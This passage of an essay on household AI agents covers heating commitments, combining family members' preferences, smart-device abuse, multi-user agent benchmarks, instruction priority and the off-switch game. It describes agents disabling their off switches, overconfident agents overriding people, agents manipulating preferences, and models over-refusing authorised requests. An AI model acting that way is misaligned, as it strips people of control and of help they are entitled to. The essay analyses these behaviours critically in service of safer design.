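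The last term is a compromise. If Mara could cancel everything immediately from the sofa, the commitment would do little, but if she couldn't leave for a month, she could be stuck in a bad arrangement. Under these terms, she can have heat the same evening after a two-minute wait, but the commitment itself stays in place until morning. Without a review date, a commitment might outlast the reason for it, and Mara could be held to a rule she had forgotten making.

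### Four weeks at 19 °C

Suppose Mara keeps this commitment in place five evenings a week for four weeks, and the agent counts the evenings when she overrides it. Here are two ways the month might go.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 7 of 20 |
| Second case | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 12 of 20 |

The first case looks like fading lapses, so the agent should keep to the terms and say nothing until the review. The improvement could be luck. If seven overrides fell at random over 20 evenings, at least five would land in the first two weeks about 17% of the time. But the agent would act the same way whether or not the trend was real, so it doesn't need to determine that yet.

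The second case is harder to put down to luck. If 12 overrides fell at random, at least nine would land in the last two weeks only about 1% of the time. Something has probably changed, but the count doesn't show what. The agent should first check whether the weather turned colder, whether Joel was home more often and whether its own settings had changed. If none of these explains the rise, it should ask Mara, preferably on Saturday morning:

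> Four weeks ago you asked me to help keep the living room at 19 °C to save gas. You turned the heating up on 12 of 20 evenings, including all five this week. Do you still want to save gas this way, or would you rather try 20 °C, try a different kind of help, or stop?

The question separates the aim from the method. Mara may still want to save gas but find 19 °C too cold, much as Liz might have accepted a milder schedule. Or Mara may no longer want to save gas.

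In either case, the agent shouldn't change the aim without telling her. It shouldn't conclude from five overrides in a row that she now prefers 22 °C. Nor should it treat her success as permission to try 18 °C or make 19 °C permanent. Either change would be another case of the agent causing a drift that nobody chose.

### When earlier and later selves disagree

Mara's answer may depend on when the agent asks. In October she wants 19 °C, but at nine on a freezing Thursday she wants 22. In April, when she sees the gas bill, she may be glad she kept to 19 or regret being cold all winter.

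Her October choice, like the California households' schedules, is partly a guess about cold evenings, while on Thursday she may be choosing partly because she is on the sofa. In April she knows how everything turned out, but discomfort is easy to underrate once the weather is warm. Kanwal and Tran (2026) point out in *Constructive Alignment* that common ways of training AI already favour preferences from one time over those from another, often without anyone having decided that they should. Drawing on earlier work, they note that software that learns from demonstrations favours the preferences people had at the start, recommender systems favour what people want in the moment, and training on people's ratings favours what they think afterwards.

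One option is for an agent to act only when every version of Mara would agree. Kanwal and Tran discuss a strict rule of this kind, under which an action must be at least as good as doing nothing according to every preference the person might come to have. Doing nothing always passes, so in practice the rule would often recommend it and leave Mara without the help she asked for.

Kanwal and Tran instead propose a test of later endorsement. At the end of a chosen period, the designer asks whether the person, given their preferences at that point, would rather have had some readily available alternative. Their dissatisfaction must stay below a limit set in advance. In April the agent could ask Mara whether she would rather have had 20 °C, fewer reminders or no commitment. If she strongly wishes she had chosen 20 °C, the arrangement fails the test, however much gas it saved.

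The result depends on when the person is asked. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge this and mention that endorsement could instead be required over a longer period. For heating, asking once when the bill arrives and again during the next cold spell would be a sensible minimum.

A more serious objection is that an agent could itself cause the approval that designers use to judge it. After a winter in which the agent congratulates her and shows her charts of gas saved, Mara might approve of an arrangement she would have rejected in October. Kanwal and Tran would limit how far and how fast an agent may shift someone's preferences from where they would have been under a baseline such as minimal intervention. Suppose Mara's preferred temperature would have fallen from 21 to 20.5 °C over the winter anyway, but falls to 19 °C with the agent. The agent has then shifted her preference by 1.5 °C, which a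 limit of one degree would rule out even if she is delighted with the result.

This is a good answer in principle, but nobody can observe the winter Mara would have had without the agent. The limit also treats a sound argument the same as nagging if both move her equally far. Another of their conditions, that the agent must not make the person's factual beliefs less accurate, is easier to check in a home. A reviewer could see whether the agent's gas figures were right, although a one-sided selection of true facts could still mislead her. Mara could also write the April question herself in October, so that the agent can't choose flattering words.

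The other worry is paternalism. A thermostat that makes heat harder to get because of what Mara "really" wants may be treating her like a child. The best reply is that she asked for this small obstacle to serve her own aim, and she can opt out. This doesn't fully answer the worry, since on Thursday evening she is asking for something else, but people make similar arrangements with friends without giving up their independence.

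That reply doesn't work if Mara never made a commitment. In that case the agent should only show her the pattern and offer help. Kanwal and Tran would sometimes allow more, arguing that non-intervention is an inadequate baseline when someone's existing preferences reflect addiction, discrimination or violence, and that intervening may then protect the person's ability to choose. That may be right for a doctor treating an addiction, but it is a weak justification for intervention by a household device such as a thermostat, which has no reliable way to tell an addiction from an ordinary preference.

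For most household habits, the agent can respect both Mara's earlier decision and what she wants in the moment. It can use her October decision to choose what to prepare and show her, and she can still have a warm room on Thursday. In April she can decide whether to repeat the arrangement. This works because one warm evening does little harm. Someone who has asked for help to stop gambling on the living-room screen might reasonably ask for a much stronger commitment than Mara's, because a single evening could do damage that no later review would undo.

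## Serving several people in one home

Mara, Joel and Ines all use the same dial, and the thermostat records only a time and a temperature, so it may be wrong to count all twelve overrides in the four-week review as Mara's. If Joel made seven of them, Mara turned the heating up on five evenings out of twenty and may be keeping to her aim quite well.

### Habits that nobody has

Suppose the heating goes up at nine every evening for a week. Mara raises it on Monday, Wednesday and Friday, Joel on Tuesday and Saturday, and Ines on Thursday and Sunday. The log shows what looks like a nightly habit, but no one person raises the heating every night. A disagreement can also look like a routine in the log. If Joel sets the thermostat to 23 °C at eight and Mara puts it back to 19 °C at ten, it might learn to schedule a two-hour warm period that neither of them wants.

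Many shared devices don't keep separate records for each person. *Strangers in the Room* (2020) mentions smart televisions that don't tell their owners apart and speakers that keep a single log of everyone's requests.

An agent can try to work out who is acting. A smart speaker can compare a voice with stored samples, an app can use the signed-in account, and a phone can report which room it is in by detecting a Bluetooth beacon. All of these methods miss some people. Voice matching can't identify someone who turns a dial without speaking, and a phone's location doesn't show which of two people on the sofa got up. *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes* (Zeng and Roesner, 2019) describes a boy who was too young to have a phone but controlled devices through the family's Amazon Echo.

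Errors in identifying who used a device most distort the record of the person who uses it least. Suppose Mara adjusts the thermostat 90 times and Ines 10 times, and the agent identifies the right person 90% of the time. Ines's record will then contain nine of her own adjustments and nine of Mara's. If Mara always chooses 22 °C and Ines always chooses 19 °C, Ines's record will average 20.5 °C. An agent that left doubtful entries unassigned would learn more slowly but could avoid many of these mistakes.

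Suman, Rivest and Etemad (2021), in *Towards Personalization of User Preferences in Partially Observable Smart Home Environments*, identified people by the temperature and humidity they preferred during different activities. The method was highly accurate with up to five simulated people. But it would be a poor fit for an agent that also has to notice when people change their minds, because if Mara began to prefer a warmer bedroom, the software might mistake her for someone else.

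Identifying who turned the dial each time also reduces privacy, because the system then has a record of who was in which room and when. *On the Principle of Accountability* (2020) describes earlier research in which a husband used a smart lock to monitor when others came and went, and landlords read transcripts from smart speakers. For heating, it is simpler to ask each person what temperature they would like, store the answers by name and leave the dial turns anonymous.

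### The person who adjusts most

If an agent does learn from adjustments, it favours whoever makes the most of them. Suppose Joel sets the living room to 23 °C ten times in a month and Mara sets it to 19 twice. The average setting is

(10 × 23 + 2 × 19) / 12 = 22.3 °C

Giving each person equal weight produces

(23 + 19) / 2 = 21 °C

If Joel adjusts the thermostat more often than Mara does, he may care more about the temperature, or he may just sit closer to the thermostat. *Who's In Control?* (Geeng and Roesner, 2019) reports that in some of the homes studied, roommates controlled the temperature through an app that others in the home didn't use. An agent that counted adjustments would give those others no weight.

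The imbalance can also grow. Once the thermostat has learned 22.3 °C, Joel has less to correct and Mara has more. Her share of the recorded adjustments will recover if she keeps turning the heat down, but if she gives up and wears a T-shirt indoors, the agent may treat her lack of adjustments as agreement.

### Rules for combining wishes

Suppose the agent asks everyone instead, and Mara wants 19 °C, Ines 20 °C and Joel 23 °C. The table compares several rules by how far the resulting temperature is from what each person wants. As a simplification, every degree counts equally for everyone.

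| Rule | Living-room temperature | Total distance from the three wishes | Largest distance for one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 20.7 °C | 4.7 °C | 2.3 °C |
| Median, the middle wish | 20 °C | 4 °C | 3 °C |
| Turns | 19, 20 and 23 °C on successive evenings | 5.3 °C on average | 4 °C |
| Priority for Joel's need | 23 °C | 7 °C | 4 °C |
| Separate rooms | 19, 20 and 23 °C at once | 0 °C while they are apart | 0 °C |

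Among the rules for a shared room, the median has the smallest total distance from people's preferred temperatures, but it leaves Joel three degrees colder than he would like. The mean is closer to what he wants, but he can raise it by exaggerating. If he claims to want 26 °C, the mean rises from 20.7 to 21.7, while the median stays at 20. If he claimed 30, the mean would be 23, his real preference.

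Joel can't gain by misreporting under the median rule. Any claim above 20 leaves the result at 20, and any claim below it makes the room colder. Mara is in the mirror-image position, and Ines already has the temperature she asked for. This protection depends on several conditions:

- The family is choosing a single number, and each person likes the result less the further it is from their ideal in either direction. Someone who would accept 18 °C with a blanket or 23 without one, but dislikes everything in between, doesn't fit.
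- Each person counts once. The median of the twelve dial settings in the earlier example is 23 °C, which is even more favourable to Joel than their mean.
- The number of wishes is odd, or there is a fixed rule for ties that doesn't average the middle two.

The last condition matters for couples. With only two people, the usual median is the average of their wishes. If Mara wants 19 degrees and Joel wants 23, the result is 21, and Joel could get 23 by claiming to want 27. They could prevent this by agreeing on a third value in advance, such as 20, and taking the median of all three. But whoever proposed that value would in effect set the temperature whenever it fell between their two wishes.

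The median can be unfair even when everyone answers honestly. If the family's wishes stay the same all winter, Joel will be cold every evening. If he has a medical reason for needing warmth, the family could set a minimum of, say, 21 °C before applying the median. People can exaggerate their needs too, but the thermostat shouldn't require medical proof, and his family can judge his need better than it can. Needs can also conflict, as they would if Joel lived with the ThermoCoach participant who vetoed a warmer bedroom because of her hot flushes. Separate rooms may then be the only good answer.

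Taking turns works better for media, since a quiz show and a crime series can't be averaged. For heating, a sensible order would be to heat rooms separately where possible, then set limits to meet individual needs, and then use the median preferred temperature for whatever the family still has to share. This order is based on arithmetic and judgement, since the field studies described here didn't test such rules.

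### The power of the installer

Any rule also depends on who can change it. Geeng and Roesner studied 18 participants, according to *A Survey of User Perspectives on Security and Privacy* (2022), and paid particular attention to the person who first wanted the devices, whom they called the "smart home driver". According to *On the Principle of Accountability*, drivers were usually men. They were more interested in learning how the devices worked, and other residents relied on them to make changes and fix problems. The study also found partners who disagreed about giving a cleaner a door code, siblings who locked each other's media accounts as a punishment, and parents and children who competed over what an Amazon Echo played.

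Zeng and Roesner built an app to share control more evenly and tested it for about a month with 19 people in seven households near Seattle. The app could restrict a device by person or location, or let someone without permission request it. One woman gave her husband the same permissions as a child because he had once caused confusion by pairing some devices several times. This stopped him from changing the access rules or reorganising the devices.

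Most households tried the restrictions for a few days and then settled on the least restrictive settings. People said they trusted each other, or that they wanted to be able to turn off a forgotten lamp from anywhere. Some also found the settings complicated. The only household that kept any restrictions was a group of roommates who had reserved the lights in each bedroom for its occupant, and none of them ever tried to switch on another's light.

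Zeng and Roesner's study is decent evidence that families who get on well don't need elaborate permissions for lamps. It is weak evidence about anyone else, because they recruited people interested in smart homes and deliberately excluded abusive relationships. The participants also chose their own devices, and presumably avoided ones that worried them.

Koshy, Park and colleagues (2021), in *We Just Use What They Give Us*, surveyed people online and interviewed some at length. They found that shared homes commonly have "pilots", who add new functions, and "passengers", who don't. This division affected how people formed habits around devices. Homes reflected the pilot's values, which made it harder for passengers to fit the devices into their lives. An agent that learns from everyone's behaviour in such a home may therefore be learning the pilot's preferences.

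More recent studies describe similar arrangements. In *Control in Context* (2026), one participant said if they added a routine in a particular app, "[my wife] can't change it." A participant in *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (2026) said their father had bought the family's camera and only he could manage, delete or share its recordings.

A household agent could reduce this imbalance by inviting every resident to set it up and by letting people without the app change settings at the wall. Geeng and Roesner likewise recommended mechanical switches for basic functions. The installer isn't entitled to choose everyone's temperature, though they may still need to be the only person who can replace a faulty sensor.

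### Children, guests and carers

Children usually have the least control. *You Can't Just Automate It* (2026), a study of Taiwanese families, notes that they can still influence household energy use if they have real responsibility and access. Two mothers in Zeng and Roesner's study cared more about limiting screen time than restricting lamps, while another parent trusted her son enough to let him switch lights on and off from school. Parents can reasonably limit Ines's viewing, but the agent should record those limits as her parents' rules. If she stops watching at ten because the player switches off, that doesn't show that she endorses stopping then.

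Guests need simple controls that expire. One mother wanted visitors and her nanny to control devices only while they were in the house, but never added the nanny to the app because it was too much trouble. Another participant let her mother-in-law use the Echo instead, which bypassed the app's restrictions. Anyone in a room should probably be able to work its lights without an account.

An agent can also miss guests if it only looks for unfamiliar phones on the Wi-Fi. *Security and Privacy Perspectives of People Living in Shared Home Environments* (2024) reports that 118 of 149 people in shared homes had given every visitor the Wi-Fi password and never changed it. The phone of a friend who visits every month would look familiar, so the agent might count the friend as a resident.

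Carers often adjust devices for somebody else. A nurse who turns up the heating for a patient isn't expressing a preference of her own, so a record that correctly identifies her would still be misleading. Carers also have little say over what devices record about them. The British domestic workers in *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* generally felt able to decide what to install and whom it recorded in their own homes, but not in their employers' homes. An agent should tell carers what it stores about them and delete their data when the job ends.

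### Home devices and coercive control

*Internet of Things (IoT) and coercive control*, from Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, defines coercive control as a pattern of abusive behaviour over time that creates fear and denies someone independence within a relationship. Smart devices let an abuser continue that pattern from a distance. *Tech torment* (Pelletiere, 2018) gives examples such as a thermostat suddenly rising to 100 °F (38 °C) and music blasting through the home.

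Reliable figures on abuse through home devices are scarce. SBS's *Thermostats, Locks and Lights*, an early report on the problem, found nobody who appeared to be tracking cases. NO MORE's *Lessons from the Frontline* reports that referrals to the technology-abuse team at Refuge, a British charity, rose by 78% between the financial years 2024/25 and 2025/26, and that disclosures of smart-device misuse kept growing. The 78% covers all kinds of technology, and greater awareness may account for some of it, so it doesn't measure how common abuse through home devices is.

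Zeng and Roesner cite research in which abusers harassed people by remote control and passed it off as automatic behaviour. A learning agent would make that excuse more believable and could even make it true. If someone keeps turning off the heating while their partner is home alone, the thermostat may learn to do so without further instruction, and the partner's attempts to turn the heating back on may look like exceptions to the household's routine.

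Some protections are straightforward. The thermostat's wall controls should always work, and no remote user should be able to disable them. The thermostat should reject dangerous temperature settings and show people in the room when someone has changed a setting from elsewhere. It shouldn't learn a routine from remote changes that people at home keep reversing.

Other features can help either the victim or the abuser. A log of remote changes may give a victim evidence, but it may also show the abuser when the victim was home. A notice that a victim has deleted their history could put them in danger. Zeng and Roesner point out that parents can use administrator rights to protect children, while abusers can use the same rights to dominate a partner. They also say their own app wouldn't stop a malicious administrator. An agent can't reliably use a log to tell these cases apart, so it is better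 to limit what any administrator can do to another adult than to have the agent try to diagnose abuse.

### Testing agents with several users

Language models usually treat everything they receive as coming from one user. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested how well 26 models could serve several people in simulated offices. There were three kinds of task:

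1. Several people gave instructions, some of which conflicted. The model had to follow those with the highest authority, such as a chief executive's order over an engineer's, and carry them out correctly.
2. The model guarded confidential information, such as salaries. It had to answer authorised people and refuse others, some of whom lied about their permissions or put it under pressure.
3. The model had to find a meeting time that suited everyone required to attend, sometimes by asking for availability that people hadn't yet shared.

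The table gives the results for four models, with each score out of 100.

| Model | Chose the right instructions | Carried them out | Kept information private | Served authorised people | Arranged the meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |

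GPT-5.6 Sol revealed almost no private information, but it also failed to help many people who were entitled to an answer. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of a conversation to 91.1 in the tenth. A family may talk to the same assistant for years, so separate software needs to control which of the family's private records the model can read.

The meeting task most resembles choosing a temperature. When Yang and colleagues had a single organiser give four models the same constraints on everyone's behalf, success rose by 15–32 percentage points. Keeping track of separate people was evidently a large part of the difficulty. A household agent could store each person's wish separately and use ordinary code to calculate the median.

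Models may also have biases about whose preferences matter. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 6.7 points lower when the person with the most authority had a junior job title, despite instructions that titles didn't decide authority. The other three models tested this way showed no clear change. A model with the same bias might side with Joel over Ines about her own bedroom.

The tests used invented people, and families have no equivalent of a chief executive. More importantly, the tests checked whether models followed a policy that someone else had written. Yang and colleagues leave the general problem of combining preferences to future work, so even a perfect score wouldn't show whether to set the living room to 20 or 21 °C.

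*SHACR* (Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan, 2026) looks for conflicts between automation rules. In one example, a robot vacuum sets off a motion sensor, the system registers that someone is home, and another rule unlocks the front door. The software gives a language model a map of how devices affect each other, and a person must approve any repair. On 203 rules from 70 apartments in one building, the map raised the F1 score from 0.59 to 0.79, and adding worked examples raised it to 0.95. Software of this kind could detect that Mara's rule sets 19 °C while Joel's sets 23 °C, but it couldn't determine who should give way.

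In *Plural Voices, Single Agent*, Chandra and Navneet (2025) present an agent design that tries to mediate between people, such as a child who likes bright lights and a neurodivergent relative who needs dim ones. They refined it in a two-hour online workshop with 12 participants. Their preliminary results favour one agent over several cooperating ones, but the fairness scores are 90% and 85% in the abstract and 82% and 61% in the introduction. The design is more useful than the scores until someone explains this discrepancy. It includes controls for how much the agent may decide, which would suit a home where Joel welcomes automation and Mara doesn't.

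### What the agent may tell other people

The same design includes daily reports to parents on their children's activities, which Chandra and Navneet say helped prevent family conflicts. Such reports may suit a six-year-old, but a teenager who knew her parents would receive a summary of her evening might stop using the assistant, or use it only for things she didn't mind them seeing.

People in a home need to know what shared devices are doing and how to change them. They seldom need to know about each other's habits, aims or lapses. Suppose Joel asks the agent some questions:

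| Joel's question | What the agent can tell him | What it should keep private |
|---|---|---|
| Why is the living room at 19 °C? | A schedule keeps it there until eleven, and he can raise it now | Mara's reasons and how often she has overridden it |
| How much gas did we use this month? | The household total | Each person's share |
| Who was watching television at two in the morning? | It doesn't report on individual viewing | Whether anyone was watching |
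| Is the front door locked? | Yes or no | Who last came in |

The agent has to refuse consistently. If it answered "nobody" after quiet nights and refused only when Ines had been up late, the refusal would give her away. It also shouldn't lie to protect someone, because then the family couldn't rely on its answers about the door. In a family of three, even a careful answer can reveal something, and Joel will probably guess who set the schedule.

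Some exceptions to privacy are reasonable. The agent should tell everyone about smoke or a gas leak, and an older person might agree to let it alert a daughter if nobody has moved in the kitchen by noon. People should normally decide for themselves whether the agent shares their information, and should be able to withdraw their consent without the agent announcing it.

Mara's commitment is harder to keep private because it affects a shared room. The agent agreed to wait two minutes when she turns the dial, but if it can't tell who is turning it, Joel will have to wait too. She could limit the delay to changes made from her own phone, so Joel wouldn't need to know about it. If she also wants the delay on the dial, the agent should tell her before applying it that Joel and Ines will have to know about it and be able to skip it. They still don't need to know how often she has turned up the heating.

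## Taking instructions and correction

When Mara turns the dial at nine on a weekday, her instruction to the thermostat conflicts with the commitment she made on a Saturday. Her commitment has written terms for that case, but most conflicts between instructions don't. A household agent therefore needs a general order of authority among its sources of instruction.

| Source | Example | What can set it aside |
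|---|---|---|
| Safety limit | The house never gets cold enough for the pipes to freeze | Nothing anyone says to the agent in passing |
| Present instruction | "Make it 22 now" | A safety limit |
| Standing instruction or commitment | "Keep the hall light off after ten" | A present instruction, for as long as that lasts |
| Confirmed preference | Mara's answer that she likes 20 °C on ordinary evenings | Any of the above |
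| Inferred routine | The heating usually goes up at nine | Any of the above |

Safety limits have to be few and specific. If they covered everything that might be bad for someone, a manufacturer could use them to refuse a late film. They should cover only physical dangers, such as burst pipes or a disabled smoke alarm. When a limit blocks a request, the agent should offer the nearest safe alternative. In an example from *When Robots Say No* (2025), a supervisor asks a robot to lift an overloaded crate, and the robot declines but offers to bring a dolly. Similarly, if Joel switches off the heating before a winter holiday, the thermostat could offer to keep the house at 7 °C.

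An instruction should override a weaker one only where the two conflict. If Joel says "turn on all the lights" at eleven, the hall light should come on, but the standing instruction should apply again the next night. If Mara has set a maximum of 21 °C and says "a bit warmer" when the room is at 20, the agent can satisfy both instructions by heating to 21. If she asks for 23, the agent should heat to 23 that evening.

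Inferred routines come last because nobody stated them. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, has a similar rule. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a preference inferred from context never overrides an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority, and a one-off request doesn't become a lasting preference unless the user says so. Thirty evenings at 22 °C would be a good reason to ask Mara again about her 20 °C answer, but not to replace it.

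### A command that breaks the speaker's own commitment

Suppose Ines has told the player, "Don't start another episode after eleven, even if I ask." At half past eleven, she asks for one. If the player always follows the present instruction, her commitment has no effect, but if it always follows the commitment, it refuses a direct request because of something she said weeks ago.

The case for obeying at once is that Ines may know something now that she didn't know then. Her first lesson may be cancelled, or a friend may be staying over. The player can't tell from the request whether it is a lapse. Refusing may also achieve little, since she can watch the episode on her phone.

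On the other hand, Ines foresaw this exact request and asked the player to ignore it. If the player always complies, the words "even if I ask" have no effect, and people who want this kind of help can't get it.

If she agreed to a delay beforehand, the player can partly respect both instructions. It could show her what she said, wait ten minutes and then play the episode if she still wants it.

To compare the three responses, let q be the probability that Ines would endorse watching the episode. Suppose that an episode she regrets costs 2 and that refusing one she would endorse costs 3. The wait costs 0.2 and prevents half of the episodes she would regret. The expected costs, all based on invented figures, are:

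- obeying at once: 2(1 − q)
- waiting: 0.2 + (1 − q)
- refusing: 3q

Waiting is best when q is between 0.3 and 0.8, a wide range that suits an agent with little idea whether the request is a lapse. But if the request is to open a gambling app and the harm from a regretted session is 20, refusing is best whenever q is below about 0.78. A large possible harm can therefore justify refusing even when the person probably means what they say.

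The agent should refuse a request only under terms the person wrote, and those terms should include a way to cancel, such as giving a day's notice. It should never refuse because of an aim it has inferred. When Ines first says "even if I ask", the player should ask how long she wants it to keep refusing, because at half past eleven it will be too late to settle that calmly.

### Why uncertainty is a reason to accept correction

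People also need to be able to stop an agent that has misread them. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, examined when a robot would have a reason to let them. In their mathematical model, the robot wants to do whatever is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It has three options:

1. It can act directly and bypass the person, for example by disabling its off switch.
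2. It can announce the action and wait, and the person then either allows it or switches the robot off.
3. It can switch itself off, which has a value of 0.

Suppose the thermostat plans to heat the living room to 22 °C. It thinks there is a 70% chance that this is worth 2 to Mara and a 30% chance that it is worth −3. If the thermostat bypasses her, the expected value is

0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5

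If it leaves the override working, and Mara stops the heating only when she doesn't want it, the expected value is

0.7 × 2 = 1.4

The difference of 0.9 is the expected harm that her override prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always chooses correctly, the robot never does worse by leaving the decision to them, and does strictly better whenever it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The robot benefits because it treats the person's choice as evidence of what they want. If it treated use of the off switch as random, it would have no reason to preserve the switch.

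The argument is about keeping the override available, which the thermostat can do without interrupting Mara with a question. But it assumes that correcting the agent takes her no effort, which is nearly true of a dial within reach and much less true of a setting buried in an app.

The agent must also be trying to serve the person, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes getting an agent to do this as a difficult open problem. A media player built to maximise viewing time would treat being switched off as a loss of viewing time, however unsure it was about what Ines wanted.

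### Overconfident agents and mistaken overrides

The agent has less reason to accept correction as it becomes more confident. In the table, the values are still 2 and −3, and Mara is assumed to make the wrong choice sometimes, equally often in both directions.

| Agent's confidence that Mara wants the heating | Gain from the override if she never errs | Error rate above which bypassing her looks better |
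|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.9 | 39% |
| 95% | 0.15 | 7% |
| 99% | 0.03 | 1.5% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% |

A thermostat that is 99% sure of what Mara endorses would have a reason to bypass her if she made more than about three mistakes in 200 decisions. If it got that 99% by counting dial turns, it has confused predicting her behaviour with knowing what she endorses, and it would resist correction when she most needed to correct it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence and ineffective when it had too little confidence, so making the agent doubt everything isn't a solution either.

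They also acknowledge that a person's correction can be a mistake, and give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't offer an off switch to the unaccompanied toddler it is taking to preschool. Their mathematical model of human error assumes that mistakes are random and become rarer as more is at stake. Habitual mistakes aren't random, since the sofa may prompt Mara to make the same one every evening. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any pattern of error, but the agent still needs an accurate model of the person's errors.

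This is a serious problem for household agents because an agent designed to distinguish habits from endorsed preferences is especially likely to find reasons to ignore people. If a thermostat classifies Mara's dial turn as purely cue-driven, the turn gives it no evidence about her wishes, and the argument for accepting the turn no longer applies.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that when people are not perfectly rational, a robot that infers their underlying preferences can always do better than one that follows their literal orders. But the paper also finds that the robot does worse if it is wrong about what people care about or how rational they are, and it suggests that robots should err on the side of obedience. This is good advice for heating, lights and television. An agent that wrongly obeys Mara wastes some gas, which is less serious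 than wrongly overriding her and taking away control of her own living room. The dial should work whatever the agent believes about her habits. Those beliefs should affect only what the agent prepares or suggests, and any delay she has agreed to.

The agent shouldn't provoke corrections either. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) includes a requirement that a safe agent neither block nor force its own shutdown. A thermostat that overheated a room to see whether anyone would object would break the requirement not to force shutdown.

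Even a person who never makes mistakes may lack information that the agent has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example in which someone wants an assistant to delete files. Only the person knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows which version the deletion code suits. If the assistant always waits for approval, the average payoff is 1. Running the older type of code without approval raises the average to 1.75, because that code does little harm on the wrong system. In a home, the thermostat might have a forecast of a hard frost, while only Mara knows that she is about to leave for the weekend.

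Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant can tell a rational person everything it has observed, it can leave every decision to them without loss. Limited communication can instead make it defer less. This is a good theoretical reason to show people the relevant facts next to the override, although no thermostat display could show everything.

### What an override can mean

A person who reverses an agent's action may want very different things to happen next. Suppose the agent has been heating the living room to 22 °C at nine, and Joel turns the heat down to 19 °C.

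| Meaning | Possible reason | What the agent should do | When this ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not now | He is hot after cooking | Keep 19 °C tonight and leave the schedule alone | The next morning |
| Not in this situation | A guest is sleeping on the sofa | Stop preheating whenever someone sleeps there | When someone removes the condition |
| Never | He doesn't want the room preheated | Stop preheating altogether | When someone withdraws the instruction |
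| Stop learning from this | He is testing the radiators this week | Follow the dial but leave the week out of its learning | On a date he chooses |

An agent should treat an unexplained dial turn as "not now". If Joel meant "never", he will have to turn the heating down again tomorrow, which is a small nuisance. If he meant "not now" and the agent took it as "never", the family could lose a useful setting without knowing why. The app could offer the other three choices for the rest of the evening, without requiring an answer.

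A temporary correction still has to last long enough. A participant in Yang and Newman's study called the Nest thermostat "arrogant" because it changed a temperature that he or she had meant to last all evening. Another participant had often told the thermostat that he was home when it registered the house as empty. When it stopped switching to its energy-saving temperature, he suspected that he had corrected it too often. Months later, he decided that it was just in a bad place to detect movement. He had no way to check whether the thermostat had treated several temporary corrections as a permanent instruction.

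Yang and Newman propose *exception flagging*, in which the agent learns from ordinary behaviour and people mark only the actions it should ignore. This takes less effort than a special training period or regular reviews. But people may not realise at the time that their behaviour is exceptional, and Yang and Newman say it is unclear when to ask them about it later. The family with the pregnant daughter could have flagged her visit when she arrived, but someone coming down with flu might know only afterwards. So people should also be able to mark past dates, so that "ignore 3–7 November" removes those days from what the agent has learned.

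### Reasons people can correct

A thermostat could display "Heating to 22 °C because someone raised it on 18 of the last 20 weekday evenings", with buttons for "not tonight" and "forget this pattern". Yang and Newman call this kind of help *incidental intelligibility*. They suggest putting small explanations into tasks people are already doing, because their participants rarely wanted to study how the thermostat worked until something went wrong.

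In *Exploring the Design Space of User-System Communication for Smart-home Routine Assistants*, Chiang, Chang and colleagues (2020) studied what people want to know when an agent makes a mistake. Twenty people in Taiwan each acted out 12 scenes in a laboratory that looked like a living room. A researcher secretly controlled the lights, television, fan and air conditioner to simulate software that predicts what a person wants. Sometimes a device came on too early or too late, or the wrong one came on.

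Participants saw confidence messages such as "I have 20% confidence that you want to turn on the lights." These were not always clear, and one participant wondered if 20% meant that the system was actually 80% confident. Mistakes made with high confidence annoyed people most. After one, a participant wanted to know which of her actions had misled the system so that she could weaken the connection. A count of the evenings the system had learned from would help her more than a percentage, because she could point out, for example, that a guest was there on half of them.

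Participants tolerated some mistakes. One said that if he wanted the lights and the television came on instead, he would accept it because he might have wanted both. An agent that counted his lack of complaint as approval would learn the mistake, and Chiang and colleagues warn that this could make its predictions worse over time.

People described four ways they would improve the system:

- changing its settings, such as how close someone must be to a device
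- teaching it by repeating an action and giving the same feedback
- simplifying the room, for example by moving the air conditioner's remote away from the television's
- complying with what the system seemed to have learned, which led one person to stare at the light switch

A person who simplifies or complies is adapting to the agent. The agent's predictions may then improve even though it understands the person no better, and the log will contain behaviour that the agent itself caused. Easy controls would reduce the need for people to adapt.

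The study can't show how people would treat such an agent after months at home. Participants were 20 to 33 years old, acted alone and only imagined wanting the devices. Of the 11 who mentioned how fast the system should learn, nine expected it to know their routines within a week, which is too short to include many exceptions.

### Undo, deletion and a full reset

Undo should restore what the agent had learned before the change, as well as the temperature. If Mara accepts a new schedule on Saturday and dislikes it by Thursday, one button should bring back the old schedule, including any conditions attached to it. An undo that expires after ten seconds is no use for heating, because people need several evenings to judge the change.

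Deleting an inference may not remove it for good. If Mara deletes "wants 22 °C at nine" but the agent keeps the thirty dial turns that led to it, the agent will probably reach the same conclusion the next time it updates. To prevent this, the agent has to exclude those dial turns from future learning or keep a note that blocks the conclusion. Such a note records what she deleted, so she should also be able to erase the dial turns and leave no note.

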